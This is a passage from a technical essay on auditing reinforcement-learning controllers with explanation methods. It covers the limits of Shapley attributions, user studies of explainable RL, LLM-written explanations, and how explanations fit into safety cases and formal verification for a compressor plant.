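The most informative test is to treat the explanation as a claim about what the policy will do next. The developer reports that the forecast contributed 0.575 when it rose from 0.5 to 1.0. Read linearly, that is 1.15 units of load per unit of forecast. If the forecast falls to 0.9 while the pressure stays at 7.95 bar, the load should fall by 0.115:

1.0 − 1.15 × 0.1 = 0.885

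The auditor then runs the policy and gets

0.5 − 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.21

The prediction is wrong by 0.675, about two thirds of the compressor's range. The same test gives the following results in an ordinary state, and with pressure instead of the forecast.

| Starting state | Change | Predicted load | Actual load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.7 bar, 0.8 | Forecast falls to 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
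| 7.7 bar, 0.8 | Pressure falls to 7.6 bar | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 7.95 bar, 1.0 | Forecast falls to 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.21 |
| 7.95 bar, 1.0 | Pressure falls to 7.85 bar | 1 (full load) | 0.35 |

The predictions are exact where the policy follows its ordinary formula and badly wrong near the faulty corner, so a failed prediction is a good reason to examine the policy near that state.

Shapley values divide up a difference from the baseline and are not meant as predictions, but people read them that way. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen interpreted plots of such values as control laws, and Bezold and colleagues took a negative contribution from pressure as a sign that their policy had learned the plant's limits. The last row of the table shows that even the sign can mislead. Read as a prediction, pressure's negative contribution means that lower pressure should have kept the compressor at full load,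 but the load dropped to 0.35. The auditor should test whichever reading the developer relies on in the safety argument.

A prediction also has to be specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. "The policy prioritises supply before a peak" is compatible with almost any load, whereas a handful of runs could refute "At 7.95 bar the load stays below 0.3 for every forecast".

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely tested the explanations they drew from saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

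Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. Most saliency methods blur or cover some pixels, which can create images that never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state and rendered the image from that state.

A well-known claim about Breakout is that the agent learns to aim the ball at a gap, or tunnel, in the wall of bricks. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but this is poor evidence that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, because the highlighting depends on where the tunnel is. When researchers moved the whole wall sideways, the tunnel was less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right.

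In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. The researchers fixed the score, reset it from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. All four changes affected the agent's performance, some much more than others, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was statistically significant for only one of the four.

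The third claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies in order to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies became more salient as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, that enemy's correlation was only −0.028, and none of the five showed a significant effect.

Part of this problem disappears in a plant because inputs such as "tank pressure" are already named quantities, whereas people have to guess which concept a patch of pixels in a saliency map stands for. They still have to distinguish correlation from cause and choose what to change. Overwriting only the pressure reading shows how the policy would respond to a faulty sensor. Raising the pressure in a simulator also changes the compressor loads that normally go with it, and shows how the policy would respond to a fuller tank.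 Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a memory, such as Bezold and colleagues' network.

The usual test in reinforcement learning is cruder. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. This test can give the wrong result in the faulty corner. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 reduces the load from 1 to 0.05, so the forecast clearly drove the action. But the lower load also keeps the tank below its limit, so performance improves. An explanation that correctly named the forecast would therefore score badly, because an input counts as important only if removing it makes performance worse.

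### Why an attribution may not predict anything

The failed predictions for the example controller are an instance of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function.

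The theorem concerns someone who knows only the attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near the current state, for example whether its output rises or falls with an input. It makes two assumptions:

- the input can vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user asks about
- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the current state with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere.

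Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Under these conditions, any test based on the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that a test recognises a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly rules the behaviour out when it is absent. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. If a test recognises every falling policy with a probability of at least 0.9, it also wrongly calls some rising policies falling about 90% of the time. By these measures, the test is no better than ignoring the attribution and randomly guessing "falling" 90% of the time.

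The proof uses pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave differently. Such a pair is easy to build for a controller whose only input is the demand forecast, with a baseline forecast of 0.5. Policy A raises the load steadily from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.62 at a forecast of 0.8. Policy B raises it from 0.5 to 0.66 at a forecast of 0.7, then lowers it to 0.62 at 0.8. At a forecast of 0.8, the attribution is +0.12 for both. If the forecast then rises to 0.9 and each policy continues along its current slope, A sets the load to 0.66 and B sets it to 0.58.

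An input can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the controller's output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. For the example controller at 7.95 bar and a forecast of 1.0, moving the baseline pressure to 7.575 bar gives pressure a Shapley value of exactly zero, because its effects of −0.375 with the forecast at the baseline and +0.375 with the forecast at 1.0 cancel. Yet lowering the pressure by 0.05 bar would cut the load from 1 to 0.30.

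Beechey and colleagues prove that their four conditions also single out Shapley values for continuous actions, such as a compressor load. One of these conditions, which they call efficiency, is the same as completeness. But they use the conditional version of Shapley values, which isn't linear in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. I don't find this very reassuring, since a sum of contributions still gives little information about how the load changes near one state.

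The theorem concerns worst cases, which training may rarely produce. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a simple family of models, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time at the point they examine. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, such as wine chemistry and credit applications, and three image datasets.

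Researchers trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 examples. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, recorded the network's response, and checked whether the attributions could predict it. One task was to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and another was to predict whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

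Data from plant sensors resembles the tabular datasets, so this is mildly encouraging for gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data learn simpler functions, and every method they discuss gives correct results for a linear model. That fits the example controller, whose attributions gave perfect predictions in ordinary states. An auditor who already knew that the policy was close to linear around a state could trust the attribution there, but would have to run the policy to find that out.

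Running the policy is also what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. To find out whether a model is sensitive to an input, they sample n values of it and check whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If L is the steepest possible slope and δ the range of values, the chance of detecting a real sensitivity is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the method never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten inputs at once, the number rises to roughly 20,000, which is still trivial for a small network.

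The guarantee depends on L, which can be large for a faulty policy because its output can change steeply. If the example controller were a network whose load rose from 0.23 to 1 as the forecast increased by 0.001, L would be 770, and a 90% chance of finding the defect would require about 4,400 runs for a single input. That is the worst case, in which the defect is a very narrow spike. Far fewer runs would find the actual defect because it covers a whole corner.

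### Benchmarks with a known answer

All these tests compare an explanation with the policy's behaviour. Testing whether it describes the policy's inner workings is harder, because nobody knows how a trained network arrives at its output. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that systems with known workings, such as decision trees, are usually too simple to test an explanation method, while complex systems have no known correct explanation to check against.

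Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console in software that lets gradients pass through its processor and memory. Two independent versions reproduce the memory contents and the screen exactly for all 64 games tested. Researchers can use them to check whether an attribution method finds the part of the machine that produced a pixel. So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this for the path from the joystick to the screen, but they have not ranked any explanation methods. The test also uses the mechanism of a computer rather than a learned policy, so a method that passed might still fail on a learned controller.

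Another approach is to put a known fault into a controller and test how much an explanation method helps to fix it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, EvalXRL, that does this. In one planned task, a learned controller runs the cooling in a simulated data centre. The faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high, and a controller trained on summer weather but used in winter. A coding agent based on a language model gets the broken controller and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly as it attempts repairs. The repaired controller's performance is scored from 0 to 1.

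The comparison includes a coding agent that gets a description of the fault and another with no explanation method, which might still find the fault by reading the code and running experiments. Rachum and colleagues have published only the design and their hypotheses, with a pilot study to follow, so EvalXRL doesn't yet show which methods work.

A plant auditor can use this idea before the results are available. The developer can add a small defect to a copy of the policy, such as running at full load under a narrow set of conditions the auditor chooses, and produce the usual explanation report for both versions. If the reports look alike, the method can't reveal that kind of defect. Bezold and colleagues' study did not include such a test.

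### When the provider and the examiner have opposing interests

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations have a deeper problem than mistakes when the provider doesn't want the examiner to find anything. They distinguish these adversarial contexts from cooperative ones, such as debugging, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation. Their standard adversarial example is a bank that must explain to an applicant why it refused a loan but gains nothing from helping the applicant contest the decision.

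One argument is that an explanation can serve accountability only if it is true, but a complicated model has no single true explanation. It has many defensible ones that highlight different properties of the same function, so the provider can choose the one that suits it without stating anything false.

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that give the provider this freedom.

| Choice | Evidence |
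| --- | --- |
| Explanation method | Four methods gave clearly different attributions for the same decision |
| Its settings | Counterfactuals depend on how the method measures distance; more than 100 exist for each person in a credit dataset |
| The exact model | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations differed even where they agreed |
| Reference data | In a constructed example, changing the reference group moved almost all the credit from one input to another |

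In a further test on the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision. Researchers have shown that a provider can manipulate explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

The developer of the example controller has the same freedom, even if every number it reports is correct. It could report the attribution with the normal baseline, in which pressure appears to restrain the load, and leave out the one with the baseline just outside the faulty corner. It could also report that a lower forecast would have reduced the load, without mentioning that a lower pressure would have too.

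Examiners can run the explanation method themselves, so that the provider no longer chooses the method, settings or reference data. The provider still chooses the model, however, and the work requires staff who understand the software. Running the method also doesn't show which explanation is right. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests such as weight randomisation can rule out unreasonable methods, but they see no way to decide which of two reasonable explanations is more correct.

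A regulator could instead set a protocol in advance that specifies the method, baseline, sample size and states, so that the provider can't pick the most flattering result. But a poorly chosen protocol can hide defects. For example, the normal operating point is an obvious baseline for a compressor, but using it hides the defect in the example controller. A better protocol would require several baselines, including the last state before the action changed sharply, and let the examiner add states that the provider doesn't know beforehand.

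The setting also differs from a loan application. Bordt and colleagues write about decisions on individuals, who usually see one decision and can't query the model. A market surveillance authority may obtain documentation, data and probably the weights of a high-risk controller. The developer, the operator and the regulator also all want to keep the tank from bursting, whereas a bank and a rejected applicant have no such shared interest. A developer looking for defects before installation is in something close to the cooperative context that Bordt and colleagues describe.

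That shared interest has limits. Suppose investigating a suspected defect would delay start-up at a cost of €300,000, and the defect has a 1% chance of causing €10 million of damage. The expected damage is €100,000, so a developer that considers only these costs would rather not investigate. People living near the plant might disagree. After an accident, the interests diverge further, since the explanation may determine who pays. I think the argument is weakest for explanations made during development and strongest for reports submitted for approval or after an incident.

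### Checking the explanation or testing the decisions

To check whether an explanation matches the policy, an examiner must be able to run the policy. But Bordt and colleagues conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless", because the examiner can then look for bad decisions directly.

They are right about the example controller. The earlier grid of 441 runs includes the faulty corner, and an examiner who applies the rule that the load must never rise with pressure will notice the defect without any attribution. The examiner has to supply that rule, but judging an explanation would require the same knowledge of compressors.

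The case is less clear for a larger controller. Bezold and colleagues' largest configuration has nine inputs, and 21 values of each make about 794 billion combinations. Testing them all would take about nine days at a million runs a second. The network's memory adds further possibilities that no grid of current inputs covers. An explanation can help the examiner decide what to test. If it indicates that the four most distant forecast values hardly matter, the examiner could try only three values of each and keep 21 for the other five inputs. That leaves about 331 million runs, which would take five and a half minutes.

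Atrey and colleagues recommend a similar use for saliency maps, which they consider suitable for exploring but not for explaining. This use carries a risk because an input with a contribution near zero can still change the action, so the examiner should also test a random sample of states in which the four distant forecasts vary freely.

Direct tests show less than Bordt and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They can show that the policy sets full load at 7.95 bar, but an incident investigator also wants to know which change in input would have prevented that. To find out, the investigator changes one input and runs the policy again, which produces a counterfactual explanation. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care more that the examiner, rather than the provider, designs and runs the tests.

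## Whether reviewers find faults with the help of explanations

An explanation can match the policy exactly and still mislead its reader. The Shapley values for the example controller's most dangerous action are correct, but an auditor could take pressure's negative contribution to mean that the policy respects the pressure limit, and approve the controller. Comparing the explanation with the policy won't reveal this mistake, because the error is in the auditor's interpretation. To find out how often people make such mistakes, researchers have to give them explanations and score their conclusions.

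### What to measure

An audit may require the reader to do any of three tasks. The first is to predict the policy's next action, for example that the load will be 1 at 7.95 bar and a forecast of 0.97. The second is to decide whether the policy is faulty at all, which a regulator needs to know for a permit. The third is to locate the fault, here at pressures above 7.9 bar and forecasts above 0.95, so that the developer can repair it. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others, because someone who has learned the ordinary formula predicts almost every load correctly and still misses the defect.

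Researchers use rating scales to collect opinions about an explanation, such as trust, satisfaction and a feeling of having understood. Some studies also collect predictions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants judged whether explanations of a simulated rescue team were reasonable and helpful, and predicted each agent's next move "according to the explanation". With that wording, a reader can answer correctly even if the explanation is false.

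### Judging which agent is safer

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated agent that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its method combines a local and a global explanation. The local explanation estimates the future reward and the risk of a safety violation for one action. The global explanation is a diagram in which boxes stand for groups of similar states and arrows for actions.

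The researchers divided 270 students and paid online participants into nine groups of 30. Each group received one of the three kinds of explanation for an agent with one of three safety patches. Participants watched the agent succeed under normal conditions, fail under an attack that forced it to take bad actions, and succeed under attack once patched. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

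| Explanation | Correct answers, unpatched agent under attack | Correct answers, patched agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but it did no better than the diagram alone for the unpatched agent. For the patched agents, it led by 3.7 percentage points, or ten more correct answers out of 270, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

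Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one patched and one unpatched. Between 70% and 90% of those with the combined explanation chose correctly, depending on the patch. With the local explanation, the figure ranged from 40%, below the 50% expected by chance, to 93%. Participants had already seen videos of the unpatched agent failing and the patched one succeeding. All nine groups also had an explanation, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen correctly from the videos alone.

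The diagrams also described the patched agents poorly, predicting only about a third of their actions. Participants nevertheless scored highest on these agents. They may have relied on the general idea that a patched agent avoids danger, which would not help an auditor find a fault in the patch.

### Identifying what an agent is trying to do

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can infer an agent's goal from an explanation of its decisions (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different reward functions. One collected dots, one hunted ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. An auditor faces a similar question when a controller may have learned to save energy by violating pressure limits.

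The study had 100 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
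| Rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped participants do better than guessing for all four goals. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants seem to have assumed that certain parts of the screen mattered for a goal, but the networks used other parts.

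Participants felt they understood the one-sentence description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their accuracy was 24 points lower with the description. Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor predictor of accuracy. They marked 182 answers "very confident", and about 37% of those were correct, compared with 35% of all answers. An auditor's statement that an explanation was clear is therefore weak evidence that the auditor understood the controller.

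The most useful explanation was essentially a recording of what the agent had done in similar circumstances. A plant already has such recordings in its log, and showing an auditor how the controller behaved in the past near the state in question might help more than a chart of contributions. But one game is weak evidence for that, and some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them. Towers and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so they could compare the methods only with each other and with guessing.

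### Locating the cause of a failure

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) compared participants who saw explanations with participants who did not. They trained agents to make coffee in a simple game world with odd ingredients such as lava, then changed the world so that the agents failed. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. A randomly chosen 37 also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot, showing what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly.

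The researchers produced these pictures with a network trained to predict an earlier state of the game from a later state and the action between them. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a one in 16 chance of identifying the cause.

| Change to the world | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
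| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The odds of a correct answer were about five times as high with the pictures as without them. Both groups took about the same time, a little over three and a half minutes per case. This result is the clearest evidence in these studies that an explanation can help people find a cause. Even so, nearly three quarters of the group with pictures missed the hardest change.

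The task favoured the explanation. The picture showed the world the agent had learned and the snapshot showed the altered one, so a participant could find the cause largely by comparing the two. Singh and colleagues had also deliberately trained the agents to depend on one fixed layout. In a plant, a comparable picture might reveal a sensor that someone had moved or a valve that no longer opened. It would be less useful for the example controller's defect, which is in the policy and can occur without any change to the plant.

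Participants shown pictures also reported more trust, even though the agent failed in every case they saw. The hypothesis was about trust in the agent, but at least one questionnaire item referred to "the tool", so some people may have been rating the error report. If they were rating the agent, the same explanation that helped them diagnose failures also made them more comfortable with a failing system.

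*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) used a fault much more like the example controller's. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, a program that finds video clips matching a query, such as the car starting in lane 1 and ending in lane 4. The other five watched clips that an older method, HIGHLIGHTS, had selected as important.

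According to Rachum and colleagues, the students with selected clips proposed more correct hypotheses at first, and the query program had an advantage only once students began checking their ideas. This seems plausible, since a query is most useful to someone who already suspects something. One student became so sure of an answer in a warm-up task that they never tested the last option. Groups of eight and five are too small to estimate either method's benefit reliably.

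Rachum and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see the position of its own ship. Before seeing counterfactual states, 57% of non-experts identified the flaw; afterward, 90% did. Such studies remain uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included any user study.

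### Explanations written by language models

A developer can pass a policy's inputs, action and attributions to a language model and ask for an explanation in plain English. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, tested seven language models on CartPole and Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. For each game, the models explained the agent's action in 15 states, in three separate runs.

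Experts scored each text from 0 to 2 on two measures. Soundness is whether the text describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the agent's goal. Fidelity is whether it names the inputs with the largest attributions, which the researchers calculated with integrated gradients. On Lunar Lander, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness when it wrote its explanation in a single pass, and the smallest model averaged 0.48. A typical mistake was saying that an engine corrected a tilt when it made the tilt worse. Two models designed for longer reasoning scored 1.93 or higher on both measures in both games. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

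The scoring has a problem that better models would not solve. An explanation gets zero for soundness if it contradicts the agent's objective. The researchers' example is an explanation that the agent moves away from the landing pad. A faulty agent might do exactly that, and a true explanation of its behaviour would then get zero. The prompt also asks how the action helps the agent to land safely. In one version, a second model criticises each draft but is instructed not to criticise the action itself.

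With similar instructions, a language model would probably write that the example controller runs at full load to prepare the tank for a peak in demand. This explanation mentions the forecast, which has the largest attribution, and sounds like good engineering. But it leaves out that the tank is almost full and that the policy would choose a lower load if the pressure were slightly lower. An auditor should therefore read the prompt along with the explanation, and could also ask the model for reasons against the action.

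Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the texts and took the majority verdict. On 198 Lunar Lander explanations, this panel agreed with the experts about soundness 76% of the time. A judge that approved every text would have done almost as well, at 75%, because the experts had rated 148 of them fully sound. Of the 38 texts that the experts considered unsound, the panel caught 25 and passed seven as fully sound.

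The panel did worst on texts that were partly right, scoring only one of 12 correctly. In some cases it misread harmless differences in wording. In others, it gave full marks to a text that correctly described one effect and then added something vague, such as that the action "stabilizes rotation". Belouadah and colleagues call this a "fluent partial correctness bias". No ordinary readers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed what the panel missed.

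### What students and online participants can show

The participants in the studies of xSRL, Ms. Pac-Man, the coffee-making agents and ASQ-IT were students and paid volunteers, not plant operators, safety assessors or regulators, and the systems were games or simple simulations. Such samples are good for comparing explanations under controlled conditions. They can also reveal a gap between participants' confidence and their accuracy, and there is no obvious reason to expect that gap only in amateurs.

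These studies can't show how much an explanation would help an assessor. A compressor engineer might find the example controller's defect by running the policy a few times, and the explanation would then add little. The engineer's expertise could also do harm if an explanation sounded familiar and the engineer stopped looking because of it. An audit also lasts days rather than minutes, and the assessor can ask for more data.

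Participants in the fault-finding tasks also knew that something was wrong, which an assessor doesn't know in advance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 policies have a serious defect, and assessors reject 80% of the defective policies and 10% of the sound ones. They would correctly reject 40 policies and wrongly reject 95. An explanation that made assessors more suspicious of every policy would help them catch more defects but also make them reject more sound policies, which could make the audits worse. None of these studies measured how often people report a fault in a sound policy.

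### A study with safety assessors

A study that answered the regulator's question would give assessors real review work. The researchers could train several policies for a simulated compressed-air plant and make two copies of each, one sound and one with a planted defect. The defects should vary across policies and might include running at full load in a narrow range of conditions, responding to a forecast in the wrong direction, or switching compressors too often.

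Each assessor would review eight policies, four of them defective, without knowing how many were defective. For every policy, the assessor would receive the design documents, the logs and a program for running the policy on any state. For half of the policies, they would also receive an explanation report. Different assessors would get the report for different policies, so that an easy defect didn't favour one condition. Assessors need the program even when they don't get a report, since otherwise the study would only show that some information is better than none.

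A defect would count as found only if the assessor named situations in which the policy misbehaves. The researchers would record false alarms on the sound policies and the time spent on each review, and report confidence separately. By a standard calculation, the study would need about 97 reviews of defective policies in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of defects found with explanations. That means around 50 assessors, or more if results vary a lot between people or defects. At one hour per review, each would work for a day.

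How the report presents its results also matters. Rachum and colleagues, whose planned benchmark uses coding agents instead of people, note that two descriptions of the same method can produce different scores. They also predict that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a true symptom that isn't the cause. A third condition could test this on assessors by giving them an accurate but flattering report, such as one whose only baseline is the normal operating point. If assessors found fewer defects with that report than with no report, regulators would have a reason to choose the contents of explanation reports themselves.

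## Combining explanations with tests, verification and independent protection

Even an accurate explanation describes only the policy. A permit to operate depends on the whole plant, including how often the tank pressure could exceed 8 bar and what would prevent that. A regulator therefore needs an argument that combines evidence about the policy, the compressor, the air consumers and the pressure switch. Explanations can support some parts of that argument.

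### Building a safety case

Engineers usually set out such an argument as a safety case, which uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis as possible sources of evidence.

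"The controller is safe" is too vague to support or refute. A usable claim for the example controller would be that tank pressure exceeds 8 bar less than once in 1,000 years, as long as the plant runs version 14 of the policy and the pressure sensor is accurate to 0.02 bar. This claim includes the hazard, the operating conditions and a rate that could be disproved with evidence.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes a supplier's claim about the properties of a component from an operating company's claim that a specific use is acceptably safe. The developer might claim that the load never exceeds 0.30 when the pressure is above 7.9 bar, provided the pressure reading is correct. The plant operator has to show that the reading is correct. If neither company takes responsibility for the sensor, the safety case is incomplete.

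Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, divide the work into six stages: safety scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They argue that an assessor should analyse sequences, because it is hard to call a single action in a single state safe or unsafe. With the example controller, five seconds of full load at 7.95 bar do no harm, but twenty seconds can take the tank over its limit. They also require a simulator that reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating environment, and a verification plan from a team independent of the developers.

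Their running example, a simulated vehicle that must avoid an obstacle, shows how easily a requirement can be worded ambiguously. One requirement is that the vehicle will not collide "on any mission with probability of 0.1". Presumably this means that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision, but a verification team would have to ask. The main products of the six stages include test results and a log of erroneous behaviour, but no explanation of the policy.

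An auditor can check whether an explanation directly supports each claim in a safety case, helps find better evidence for it, or adds nothing.

| Claim about the example plant | Role of an explanation | Evidence that can settle the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The load depends on the forecast | Direct support, because an exact Shapley value with a single baseline can differ from zero only if the forecast affects the load | The attribution, or two runs of the policy |
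| Above 7.9 bar, the load never exceeds 0.30 | Guides the search, because a zero gradient beside a large Shapley value points to a jump | A formal check of the policy |
| The tank stays below 8 bar | Guides the search for states to simulate | A plant model, simulations and trials |
| The pressure switch cuts the power in time | None | Tests of the switch |

The attribution directly supports only the first claim, which has little to do with safety. The three-outcome tree discussed in the section on readable policies is an exception, because reading it would immediately refute the second claim.

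### How many tests a rare defect requires

If a fraction q of the states the plant visits is faulty, n independent random tests miss the fault with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

Bezold and colleagues explained 120 states with SHAP. If one state in 1,000 lies in the example controller's faulty corner, the same number of tests would miss it with probability 0.999¹²⁰ = 0.89, and 3,000 tests would miss it with probability 0.05. In service, about 6,300 of the controller's 6.3 million decisions a year would fall in the corner, which could mean ten minutes of full load once a week.

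The formula assumes independent tests, but consecutive log records are far from independent. A developer who checks 3,000 of them in a row covers just over four hours of operation and may miss the January peak.

Tests without a failure also support only a limited claim. After n such tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000. To support a claim of less than one bad decision a year, the developer would need about 19 million such tests. A computer can run a small policy 19 million times in seconds, but the developer still needs a rule for identifying a bad decision.

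Operating experience accumulates much more slowly. Under IEC 61511, the lowest rate an analyst may assume for an ordinary controller is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating even that rate at 95% confidence would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider testing alone insufficient when people need very high confidence in a system. They also want a thorough understanding of how its critical components work internally and interact. Post hoc explanations can make testing more efficient, but they don't provide this understanding, because two policies can have the same attribution and behave differently.

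### Using explanations to choose the tests

Suppose an explanation leads the developer to test high pressures combined with high forecasts, and one in ten states in that region is faulty. Thirty random tests there would miss the defect with probability 0.9³⁰ = 0.04, slightly lower than the probability with 3,000 tests across all visited states. If the explanation pointed to the wrong region, all thirty tests would miss the defect.

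*Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) describes ARLIN, a toolkit that MITRE, an American research organisation, built for this kind of search. ARLIN runs a trained policy and records each state, action and reward, along with data from inside the network. It then groups similar records and compares the return predicted by the policy's value function in each group with the reward the policy received.

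Tapley and colleagues tried ARLIN on a publicly available policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. In one group of final states, both the expected return and the reward were low. Pictures of those states showed the craft hitting the ground hard, which the researchers call an expected failure. In another group, the expected return was high but the reward was low, and the craft had drifted off the screen. They call this an unexpected failure. ARLIN also maps the routes between groups, so a developer can look for the actions that led to a failure and test the states along the way.

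The same comparison could expose the example controller's faulty corner, where the critic overestimates the return at full load, but only if the recorded runs contain wrong forecasts. Tapley and colleagues demonstrated ARLIN on a single policy and did not measure whether it finds more faults than random testing.

An explanation method had a more direct effect on live trials in two commercial cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes these trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. Every five minutes, a set of neural networks predicted the energy use and future sensor readings for up to 100,000 possible actions, and the software picked one.

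Most of the early training data came from a rule-based controller that rarely changed its settings. The networks often learned to make predictions from the state of the plant alone, ignoring the actions. Their average error was low, but a controller can't choose between actions if it ignores their effects.

The engineers found the problem through sensitivity analysis. In one test, they started from a chiller setpoint of 42°F, moved it half a degree up or down, and compared the change in predicted energy use with the change they expected from plant data and their own knowledge. They collected a few dozen such relationships and made the average error across them the main criterion for deploying a new model. To meet that criterion, they reduced the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and accepted a larger overall prediction error in some cases.

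This is a stronger use of an explanation method than putting a chart in a report, because the engineers stated the right answer beforehand and a wrong answer counted against deployment. Its weakness is that somebody has to think of each relationship and choose which states to test it in.

### What a formal check proves

Formal verification avoids this dependence on the choice of test states. A verifier takes the policy, a range of input states and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every state in the range. It can produce a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer if the network is too large.

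One common technique calculates with whole intervals instead of single numbers. For pressures from 7.9 to 8.5 bar and forecasts from 0 to 1, the ordinary formula gives

u = 0.5 − [0.4, 1.0] + [−0.2, 0.2]

so the load is at most 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.30 anywhere in that range. For a neural network, the verifier repeats such calculations layer by layer. The intervals tend to become too wide along the way, so it divides the range into smaller pieces and tries again.

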